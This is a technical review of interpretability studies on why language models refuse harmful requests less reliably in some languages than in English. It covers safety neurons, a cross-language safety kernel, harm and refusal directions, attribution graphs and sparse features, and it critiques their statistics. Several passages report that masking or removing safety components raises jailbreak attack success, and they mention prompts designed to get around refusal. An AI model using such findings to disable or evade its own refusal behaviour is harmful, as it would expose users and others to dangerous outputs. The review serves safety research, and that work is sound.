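Two studies looked for neurons that support refusal in several languages at once. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared English separately with Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. They define a neuron as a single row or column of the attention weights. For each language, they listed the 3% of neurons in each layer whose removal most changed the model's output on 802 harmful prompts, then dropped any that were also in the top 3% on 1,000 ordinary prompts. A neuron is shared if it remains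 on both the English list and the other language's list.

In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) treat English like the other languages they study. They examined the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that contain neurons in the usual sense. For each of six languages (English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali), they selected the 5,000 outputs that best combined a large rise on unsafe prompts with a clear separation between unsafe and safe prompts. The "safety kernel" is the set of outputs selected in all six languages. It makes up 0.12% of the outputs examined in Qwen3-8B and 0.15% in Llama-3.1-8B.

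The table shows how many percentage points masking added to the attack success rate on MultiJail. The random column gives two values, the first for a random set the size of the language's own set and the second for a random set the size of the shared set.

| Study | Model | Own-language set | Shared set | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | +32.6 | +11.9 | +2.7, +1.0 |
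| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | +36.0 | +5.7 | +2.8, +1.4 |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | +60.4 | +52.7 | +0.5, +1.2 |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | +49.9 | +45.1 | −1.1, −2.3 |

In both studies, the selected neurons matter far more than random ones. The evidence for a shared core is much stronger in *Safety Kernel*, where the shared set is about a quarter of the size of a language's own set but has roughly 90% of the effect. In Zhang and colleagues' study, masking the shared neurons had about a third of the effect of masking a language's own neurons on Qwen and a sixth on Llama, though they describe the effects as comparable. Only the shared-set average leaves out English, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

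Random neurons are a weak control because most have little influence on anything. Masking them can still change safety behaviour in some languages. When Xie and colleagues masked random outputs in Llama, attack success fell from 66% to 46% in Bengali and rose from 30% to 41% in Korean. With 315 prompts per language, these changes are too large to be sampling error, but they nearly cancel out in the average.

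*Who Transfers Safety?* selects safety neurons by subtracting the ordinary list from the harmful one, but on Llama the two lists overlap by 94.8% in English and 91.0% in Bengali. If both lists contain the top 3% of neurons, subtraction leaves 5.2% of the harmful list in English and 9.0% in Bengali. Bengali should then have more safety neurons than English, yet the paper reports that less safe languages have fewer. With so much overlap, many of the remaining neurons may also have only just missed the ordinary list. A better control would mask neurons that are on the ordinary list but not the harmful one.

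In a test similar to patching between languages, Xie and colleagues averaged the kernel's activity while the model wrote refusals in English and Chinese, then added four times this average to the kernel when the model answered in other languages. The average attack success rate fell from 20.2% to 12.0% on Qwen, from 36.0% to 30.7% on Llama and from 5.2% to 3.2% on Gemma-2-9B. This suggests that refusals in different languages use some of the same activity. Adding an equally large random pattern would show whether the effect is specific to that activity, and testing harmless prompts would show whether it is specific to harmful requests.

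### How much overlap chance would produce

An overlap between two lists means little without a baseline. Suppose a researcher selects 1% of Llama's 458,752 neurons in each of two languages, which gives two lists of about 4,588. If both lists are random, each neuron has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on both, so the expected overlap is

458,752 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 46 neurons

An overlap of 300 neurons would be 6.5% of each list, but more than six times the overlap expected by chance. With lists as long as those in *Soteria*, a 50% overlap would be no more than expected by chance.

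None of the shared-neuron papers compares its overlap with the overlap expected by chance in its main analysis, but *Safety Kernel* reports enough to estimate the chance figure. Each list of 5,000 is 0.57% of the outputs examined in Qwen, so there are roughly 880,000 outputs in total. Two random lists of that size would share about 28 outputs, and six would almost certainly share none, whereas the actual kernel has about 1,050.

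Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, report how much safety neurons overlap between languages in a model that handles both images and text. French, Spanish and German shared around 55–60% of their safety neurons, while Chinese shared about 30–40% with European languages. Each language's safety neurons make up at most 3% of the neurons, so chance would give an overlap of no more than about 3%. *Who Transfers Safety?* charts the number of neurons each language shares with English and links higher numbers to greater safety, but it doesn't report how many shared neurons to expect by chance.

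Random selection is too weak a baseline, though. In the Llama example, if the neurons in both lists came from the same eight of the 32 layers, the expected overlap would rise from 46 to 184. If both lists were random samples of the 5% of neurons that are most active on any text, the expected overlap would be 918, or 20% of each list. Removing neurons that rank highly on ordinary prompts reduces the overlap caused by these generally active neurons but doesn't eliminate it.

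Repeating the selection with an unrelated contrast, such as translated prompts about cooking and sport, would be more informative. If the six languages shared as many "cooking neurons" as safety neurons, the overlap would show that the model processes translated topics in similar ways, not that it has a special shared mechanism for safety.

### Retraining safety neurons and random neurons

Zhang and colleagues retrained only the English safety neurons, using harmful prompts paired with refusals in several languages. For comparison, they retrained an equal number of random neurons on the same data. Shi and colleagues made a similar comparison, with separate tests for requests whose harm came mainly from the image and mainly from the text. The last column shows the improvement from retraining random neurons as a share of the improvement from retraining safety neurons.

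| Model and test | Original attack success | Random neurons retrained | Safety neurons retrained | Share achieved by random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 10.9% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 19.9% | 19.5% | 8.8% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 31.5% | 13.1% | 2.2% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, image risk | 30.7% | 7.7% | 6.2% | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, text risk | 19.6% | 7.3% | 5.5% | 87% |

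Zhang and colleagues call the gains from random neurons marginal, but on this test that is true only of Qwen3-8B. Shi and colleagues call their safety neurons "irreplaceable", although random ones did almost as well. Training safety neurons works better, but training many other parts of a model can also produce refusals.

The training data mattered at least as much. When Zhang and colleagues retrained Gemma on English data alone, its attack success rate on translated AdvBench prompts rose from 7.8% to 42.9%. When they trained on several languages, safety also improved in a language they had left out. In one such test, Llama's attack success rate on Bengali prompts fell from 66% to 13%. Because the training prompts were all harmful, the model might also have learned to refuse harmless requests. The paper addresses this with a few examples, such as a recipe for a "chocolate bomb" dessert, but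 doesn't report a refusal rate on harmless prompts. Shi and colleagues tested their retrained model on safe prompts and found that it still answered 98% of them.

Xie and colleagues compared retraining their kernel with retraining an equally large set of English safety neurons and with ordinary LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights. They did not retrain random neurons for comparison. On Llama, attacks succeeded 5.3% of the time with the kernel, 6.8% with the English set and 4.7% with ordinary LoRA. Llama's score on a multilingual maths test fell from 0.470 to 0.461 with the kernel and to 0.381 with LoRA. The main advantage of retraining a small shared set of neurons therefore seems to be fewer side effects. All three neuron studies share at least one author, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

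### Harm and refusal inside Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, traced how a harmful prompt leads to a refusal in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and Indian languages. The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18, and writes out its reasoning before it answers. It is a mixture-of-experts model. In every layer after the first, a router sends each token to 6 of 128 groups of neurons, called experts, and a shared expert processes every token. They tested the model on 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

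A probe trained to identify the prompt's language was 99.6% accurate at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18 (chance was 17%). The model's representation of the prompt therefore seems to depend much less on language in the middle layers, though it still contains some information about which language was used.

For each language, Kompella and Mahajan computed a "harm axis", the difference between the model's average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts. At layer 11, the axes for the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with English. They conclude that the safety gap is not a failure to detect harm. But the axis was 37.4 units long in English and only 22 to 25 in the other languages, and a harm probe was about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. If refusal depends on a threshold, the weaker signal in these languages,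 about 60 to 67% as strong as in English, could still be part of the cause.

They computed a refusal direction from the difference between answers where the model refused and answers where it complied. Averaged over languages, its cosine similarity with the harm axis was at most 0.10 at every layer. A similarity of 0.10 means that 1% of the refusal direction's squared length lies along the harm axis. The similarity was slightly higher in some languages, reaching 0.15 in Tamil at layer 11. The difference between refusing and complying grew from 2.2 units at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18.

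This suggests the model detects harm in the middle layers and writes the refusal later, along a different direction. But layer 18 has unusually large residual-stream vectors, so the raw lengths probably exaggerate how late the refusal appears. The two directions also come from different positions in the text, which could lower their similarity. More importantly, adding the refusal direction rarely made the model refuse, so the direction may be a sign of refusal rather than its cause.

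Adding the harm axis worked much better. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at layer 10 for every new token, the model refused 65% of the harmful Indian-language prompts it had previously answered, and 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length restored about 13% of refusals. In a separate comparison of layers, the effect was strongest at layer 8 (93%) and fell to 29% by layer 14.

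Adding the axis during a single pass raised the log-probability of a refusal token by 1.7 when the researchers read the prediction from layer 10, but the gain had disappeared by the output. They interpret this as evidence that refusal develops as the model writes. They may instead have measured refusal too early. At the output, the token's log-probability was very low both without the change (about −38) and with it (about −40), perhaps because the model was about to begin its reasoning rather than its answer.

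### Late components, experts and repairs

Kompella and Mahajan estimated how much each component contributes to refusal by multiplying its activity by the gradient of the refusal token's logit, a method closely related to attribution patching. The expert block at layer 18 contributed +9.5 and the attention block in the same layer contributed −8.9, while all other layers were near zero. They describe the expert block as a writer of refusal and the attention block as an "opposer" that suppresses it.

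They also asked whether the same experts respond to harm in different languages. For each language and layer, they selected the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with harmfulness. They measured the overlap with English as the number of experts in both lists divided by the number in either. It was 0.43 at layer 11 and 0.027 at layer 18, compared with 0.041 for random lists. English shared 5 to 7 of its ten experts with each Indian language at layer 11, but 0 to 2 at layer 18.

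This study makes the chance comparison that the shared-neuron papers lack. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that language-specific experts at the end of the model could explain why refusal fails in one language and not another. But if no expert at layer 18 is strongly related to harm, each language's top-ten list will be mostly noise, and the lists will overlap only by chance. Comparing lists from two halves of the English prompts would test this. If those lists also barely overlapped, the low overlap between languages would be weak evidence that the experts are language-specific.

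The repair experiments tested these components more directly. The table shows the share of previously answered harmful prompts that the model refused after each change. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. In the table, a perplexity value of 1 means no change, and higher values mean damage.

| Change | Refusals restored | Perplexity relative to original |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the output of layer-18 attention | 54% | 1.09 |
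| Reduce it to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the output of the layer-18 expert block | 50% (6 prompts) | 2.16 |
| Triple the output of the layer-18 shared expert | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edit the eight top-ranked heads | 3% | 1.01 |
| Remove the four top-ranked heads | 0% | 0.94 |

Halving the attention output was the best of these repairs, and the model then refused only 1 in 35 harmless prompts. Doubling the expert block degraded the text, and the head edits did no better than the original model, which refused 3%. The comparison is rough because the tests used different prompts, and most answers in the head experiments were cut off before reaching a verdict. Perplexity was measured only on English Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2), so the loss of quality in Hindi or Tamil, where the repair is needed, could be different.

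The second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has a similar gap, complying with 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English. The same attribution method again found a late expert block that promoted refusal (+10.2 at layer 47) and an attention block that opposed it (−10.2 at layer 40). The overlap between languages' harm-related experts also peaked in the middle layers and fell to chance in the final ones. Weakening the opposing attention had almost no effect on perplexity, but the paper does not report how many refusals this restored. Strengthening the expert blocks raised refusal by 24 percentage points to 59%, but strengthening them further broke the model. This version of Qwen does not write out its reasoning, so it could not be used to test the claim that refusal develops during generation.

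Both models therefore seem to have late components that push refusal in opposite directions, but a comparison of those components between languages is missing. Kompella and Mahajan average the attributions over refused prompts, without showing whether the attention block opposes refusal more strongly in Tamil than in English. If it opposes refusal equally in both, it affects whether the model refuses but does not explain the gap between the languages.

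### What masking and repair can miss

Masking may reduce refusal by damaging a more general ability, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. For example, a model that has lost part of its ability to follow context may fail to notice harm while still writing fluently. Shi and colleagues checked for this. Masking their safety neurons raised attack success from 19.6% to 58.4% on text-based risks, but hardly changed scores on a multilingual maths test and a test of image understanding. In *Who Transfers Safety?* and *Safety Kernel*, the main tests of general ability were run after retraining, not after masking. Their judges count only successful attacks, so widespread gibberish is unlikely to explain the increases, but subtler damage could.

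The opposite error, missing a component that matters, can occur when other components compensate. If either of two heads is enough to produce a refusal, masking only one would have no effect. Later layers may also change their output to offset the loss of a component. The failed head edits in Sarvam-30B therefore don't prove that those heads are irrelevant, especially since removing four heads leaves many others intact. Testing pairs and larger groups would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and removing larger groups is more likely to damage general ability.

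A repair can also succeed without acting where the fault arose. If a Tamil prompt produces a weak harm signal early in the model, weakening a late component that opposes refusal could still restore the refusal. Similarly, retraining random neurons often improved safety, even though nobody had reason to think those neurons were at fault.

For factual knowledge, how well an edit works can depend very little on whether the edited layer carried the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers that carried a fact, then edited the model's weights to change that fact. After accounting for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in how well the edit worked. This finding may not apply to refusal, but a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited component caused the language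 gap.

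## Sparse features and attribution graphs

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most have several unrelated roles. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, attributes this partly to superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't give each concept its own neuron.

Suppose a model has two neurons but represents three concepts: weapons as the pattern (1, 0), cooking as (0, 1) and Swahili text as (0.6, 0.8). A harmless Swahili prompt that activates the Swahili pattern with a strength of 2 produces the state (1.2, 1.6). Both neurons are active, so a researcher who looked at one neuron at a time could conclude that the prompt was about weapons or cooking, although it mentions neither.

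### Rewriting a state as a few features

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to recover the separate concepts. It has many more units, known as features, than the state has numbers. For a state h, it computes

a = keep(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = Σ_f a_f d_f + b_dec

Here a_f is the activity of feature *f*, and d_f is the direction it adds to the reconstruction, ĥ. The function "keep" sets most activities to zero, for example by applying a threshold or keeping only the largest few. Training brings ĥ as close to h as possible while limiting how many features are active. The autoencoders used in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) have tens or hundreds of thousands of features, of which hundreds are active at once.

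In the toy case, the encoder can score the state (1.2, 1.6) against each of the three patterns, which gives 1.2 for weapons, 1.6 for cooking and 2 for Swahili. With a threshold of 1.7, only the Swahili feature stays active, and 2 × (0.6, 0.8) reproduces the state exactly.

Reconstructions are not exact, and the difference h − ĥ is the error. An autoencoder trained on little Yoruba text may lack features for Yoruba, and much of what the model represents about a Yoruba prompt would then end up in the error. Researchers also label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, so a label based on English texts may not hold in other languages.

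### How an attribution graph works

An autoencoder describes a state but doesn't show how the model produced it. For that, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the feed-forward neurons. Its features read the residual stream x at one layer and contribute to the feed-forward output y at that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = keep(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

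ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

E and D are the transcoder's encoder and decoder weights. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a "replacement model" that is easier to read but doesn't fully match the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy tokens, meaning those the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

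To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement by adding the missing part of each output as an error node. They also fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The corrected version then gives exactly the original output for that prompt, and they can draw its computation as a graph. The nodes are the input tokens, active features, errors and possible output tokens. Each edge shows how much a source *s* contributes directly to a target *t*:

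edge(s → t) = a_s × w_{s→t}

The weight w is the sum of all the direct routes between the two nodes. With attention fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. For example, a "harmful request" feature might receive 3 from a feature for a dangerous substance, 1 from the token "make" and 2 from an error node, for a total of 6.

In that example, a third of the input is unexplained because error nodes have no incoming edges, so the trace stops there. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* argues that such black boxes undermine the purpose of looking for an interpretable circuit. Also, because attention is held fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it.

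A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Their default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group related features by hand.

The corrected model matches the original output by construction, so the match doesn't show that both compute it the same way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this problem in a toy model whose mechanism is known. The transcoder represented a calculation with several steps as a sum of single steps, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. A graph of a refusal might similarly show a dangerous word leading directly to "I can't help", even if the model first combined that word with others.

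An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers test by suppressing or strengthening a group of features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. As with patching, the result is causal evidence about those features on the tested prompts.

### Features shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and selected the right word. Of the 27 features they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

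They tested each part by swapping features:

- They replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. This took about four times the features' normal activity in all three languages.
- They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from English. The model answered "cold" in the right language.
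- They replaced the features that track the language. The answer changed language but kept its meaning.

The swaps are good evidence that the three languages share part of the computation, because features found in English had the predicted effect in French and Chinese. The first swap used an unnaturally high strength, which suggests that the graph captured only part of the mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues tested how common it is for languages to share features by comparing the features active on paragraphs and their translations, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features were mostly specific to one language in the first and last layers and more often shared in the middle layers. Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. The small open models used in most studies of the language gap may therefore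 share fewer features than larger models do.

English still had a special role. Multilingual features had stronger direct connections to English output words, while other languages relied more on features that produce words in a particular language. Refusal might have the same bias towards English, which would fit the finding that Llama's typical refusal opening for Yoruba prompts was the English "I". However, the swap experiments did not involve refusal, or any language as rare in training data as Yoruba.

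### Features behind refusal

The refusal experiments were in English. One prompt asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which release a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku will write an advertisement for either product alone, so refusing this prompt requires it to detect the danger of the combination. Lindsey and colleagues traced the first word of the refusal, "I". In the graph, features for the two products activated features for the danger of mixing them. Those danger features activated "harmful request" features, which led to refusal features and then to "I".

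Suppressing the danger features made the model write the advertisement, although it eventually added a warning. Suppressing the "harmful request" features made it write a public safety notice instead of refusing, even though it still represented the danger. This shows directly, for one English prompt, that a model can represent a danger without refusing the request.

Lindsey and colleagues then traced 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that regularly contributed to refusals. The features formed several loose groups, which the researchers take as evidence against a single on-off classifier. Features for particular dangers were mostly active on ordinary text, while the general "harmful request" features were mostly active in conversations with the assistant. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest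 that a model learns about many dangers from ordinary text, and that later training connects them to a general feature for harmful requests.

If that later training was mostly in English, a Swahili request might activate the features for a danger but not the "harmful request" features. This would be a form of untriggered refusal. Researchers could test it by measuring both groups of features on matched English and Swahili prompts, then strengthening the "harmful request" features on the Swahili prompts.

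A second case study comes closer to explaining why a model fails to refuse. An English prompt hid a dangerous word in a puzzle, and Haiku wrote out the word and began to answer before refusing at the start of its next sentence. The graph suggested that the model assembled the word letter by letter without representing its meaning. Features related to refusal were only weakly active even after the model had written the word. Strengthening a feature for making the dangerous object could produce an immediate refusal, but strengthening features for the object in general raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most. The model seems to have recognised the topic without connecting it to the request for instructions.

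A model could fail to refuse a code-mixed prompt in a similar way if it recognised a foreign word but did not connect it with the surrounding English. The late refusal also shows that the refusal mechanism can still work after the model has started to comply.

### How often the method gives a usable account

Lindsey and colleagues judged, without a benchmark, that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Some predictions also failed. For example, one graph suggested that strengthening features for unfamiliar names should stop the model from answering a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, but it did not.

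The method could well succeed less often on the language gap. It handles prompts of up to about a hundred tokens, and prompts reach this limit sooner when the tokenizer splits words into many tokens. The transcoder may also lack the relevant features for unusual text, in which case error nodes dominate the graph. Lindsey and colleagues add that it is particularly difficult to explain why a model failed to refuse, because a graph shows which features were active but not why others stayed inactive.

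A matched prompt can help with this last problem. In the puzzle case, Lindsey and colleagues found which feature to strengthen by comparing the graph with one for a direct request that the model refused. A researcher could compare an English prompt and its translation in the same way. They would look for "harmful request" features that are active only in English, activate them in the other language, and check whether the model then refuses harmful prompts but not their harmless counterparts.

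Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for producing attribution graphs on open models, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) applies the method to multilingual models. These graphs could be used to compare refusal across languages, but no published study seems to have done so. The available multilingual evidence on refusal comes from sparse features without a graph connecting them.

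### Safety features in eight languages

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for safety features in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They translated 7,745 English questions about harmful uses of technology into Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi, and had language models judge whether each answer was harmful. For each language and layer, they selected the five features whose activity at the end of the prompt best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a harmless one. They set aside 1,500 questions for interventions.

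Safety features were most predictive in the late layers, but languages generally shared more of them in the middle layers. English shared the fewest in the late layers. On Llama, its average overlap there with any other language was at most 0.033, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number on either language's list. Two lists of five that share one feature have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11, so an average of 0.033 is equivalent to sharing one feature in three of the ten late layers and none in the rest.

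This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the English refusal direction works in every language tested, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar suggest that transfer from English may lack a geometric basis. A simpler explanation is that the lists are short. If 50 features predict harmful answers almost equally well, small differences in the data will determine which ones make the top five. English lists would be especially unstable if the models gave few harmful answers in English. Comparing the lists from two halves of the English data would test this, as with the experts in Sarvam-30B.

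The paper is also inconsistent about refusal. Its results section describes the features for harmless answers as more widely shared between languages than those for harmful answers in Llama's late layers. But its discussion section describes the features for harmless answers as more dependent on language in Llama and Qwen, and says this makes refusal harder to transfer.

The interventions show that safety and language can be hard to separate. In one experiment, Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the Vietnamese features for harmless answers and replaced the Vietnamese features for harmful answers with Chinese ones. The table compares the effects with the similarity between the Vietnamese and Chinese features (1 means identical directions).

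| Model | Similarity | Fall in harmful answers | Fall in text in Vietnamese | Fully fluent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.03 | 6.3 points | 0.4 points | 98% |
| Gemma | 0.22 | 1.9 points | 5.1 points | 90% |
| Qwen | 0.81 | 4.0 points | 61.3 points | 64% |

Greater similarity went with a larger loss of Vietnamese, as Upadhyaya and Sikdar predicted, but the comparison covers only three models. The safety result is harder to interpret. Removing features for harmless answers should make a model less safe, yet harmful answers became less frequent. The experiment also changed two things at once.

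In another experiment, removing the features for harmful answers made all three models safer in Hindi, but Llama and Qwen then wrote much less Hindi. Some of their gain could come from switching to a language in which they are safer. Gemma kept answering in Hindi, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced the whole state with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction, which removed the reconstruction error as well as the selected features. Using an unedited reconstruction instead would show how much of the change comes from the reconstruction alone. Their main experiments also lack a comparison with random features. The experiments do show that a safety edit can change the language of the answer, so researchers should measure both safety and the language of the answer.

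### An English refusal feature that reversed in Japanese

An informal study of Gemma-2-2B-IT, published as a forum post, reached the more pessimistic conclusion that a feature can signal refusal in one language and compliance in another. Its author took 200 entries from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, each in a plain version and a version designed to get around refusal. GPT-4o-mini translated them into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish, and nobody checked the translations. Gemma generated 30 tokens for each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the response was an attempt to refuse.

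The author then tested how well each of about 16,000 sparse features predicted refusal. Feature 14018 had a coefficient of +0.979 in English (p = 0.014) and −0.787 in Japanese. If the model would otherwise refuse half the time, a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature would correspond to a refusal rate of 73% in English and 31% in Japanese. Dozens of other features that predicted refusal in English either predicted it less well in the other languages or predicted that the model would not refuse.

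The post is inconsistent about which layer the feature is in. The introduction and limitations refer to the final layer, but the main result refers to layer 12, near the middle of the model. A reversal would be less surprising in the final layer, because Lindsey and colleagues found that late features tend to be specific to one language, and a feature there might mainly promote particular English words.

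With a threshold of p < 0.05, about one in twenty features unrelated to refusal will pass by chance, or up to 800 out of 16,000. The author excluded features whose activity never varied, so the true number is probably lower, but even 1,200 usable features would produce about 60 passes by chance. The "dozens" of English refusal features could therefore be mostly false positives.

Chance could also produce the reversal. The Japanese p-value was 0.999 in a test for a positive relationship, which corresponds to about 0.001 for a negative one. If 800 unrelated features passed in English, we would expect 0.8 reversals this strong in Japanese and 2.4 across the three languages. With 60 features, the expected numbers fall to 0.06 and 0.18, so chance would be a less convincing explanation.

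Even genuine refusal features would appear weaker in Japanese if researchers selected them on their English results. Suppose a feature has a true correlation of 0.1 with refusal in both languages, and researchers measure it on 200 prompts in each. It will pass the English test only if its measured correlation exceeds about 0.12. Features like this that pass will have an average measured correlation of about 0.17 in English but 0.10 in Japanese, and around 59% of them will fail the Japanese test.

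A commenter raised a different objection, that many Japanese refusals may begin with a polite preamble, so a 30-token cut-off could come before the refusal becomes explicit. Japanese also puts the verb and its negation at the end of a clause, which makes an early cut-off more damaging. The commenter suggested choosing a few typical refusal words in each language and testing whether the feature makes them more likely in English and less likely in Japanese.

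If the judge missed refusals at random, the correlation would weaken but not reverse. It could reverse only if the judge missed refusals mainly when the feature was active. Suppose the feature is active on 100 polite refusals, and the judge labels only 20 of them as refusals. The feature is inactive on another 100 responses, of which 40 are blunt refusals, and the judge labels all 40 correctly. The true refusal rate is 100% when the feature is active and 40% when it is inactive, but the rates calculated from the judge's labels are 20% and 40%.

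### What a sound test would need

A better study would select features using one set of English prompts, then measure them on a second English set for a fair comparison with Japanese. A Bonferroni correction for all 16,000 tests would require p < 0.000003, far below the 0.014 reported for feature 14018. The study should also have the model write full responses and have native speakers check a sample of the labels.

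The researcher would need to strengthen and suppress the feature in both languages to show what it does, leaving the reconstruction error unchanged and measuring refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a suitable control, a random set with the same number of features in each layer as the selected set. If strengthening feature 14018 increased refusal in English and reduced it in Japanese, while strengthening the random features did neither, the evidence that the feature's meaning changes between languages would be much stronger.
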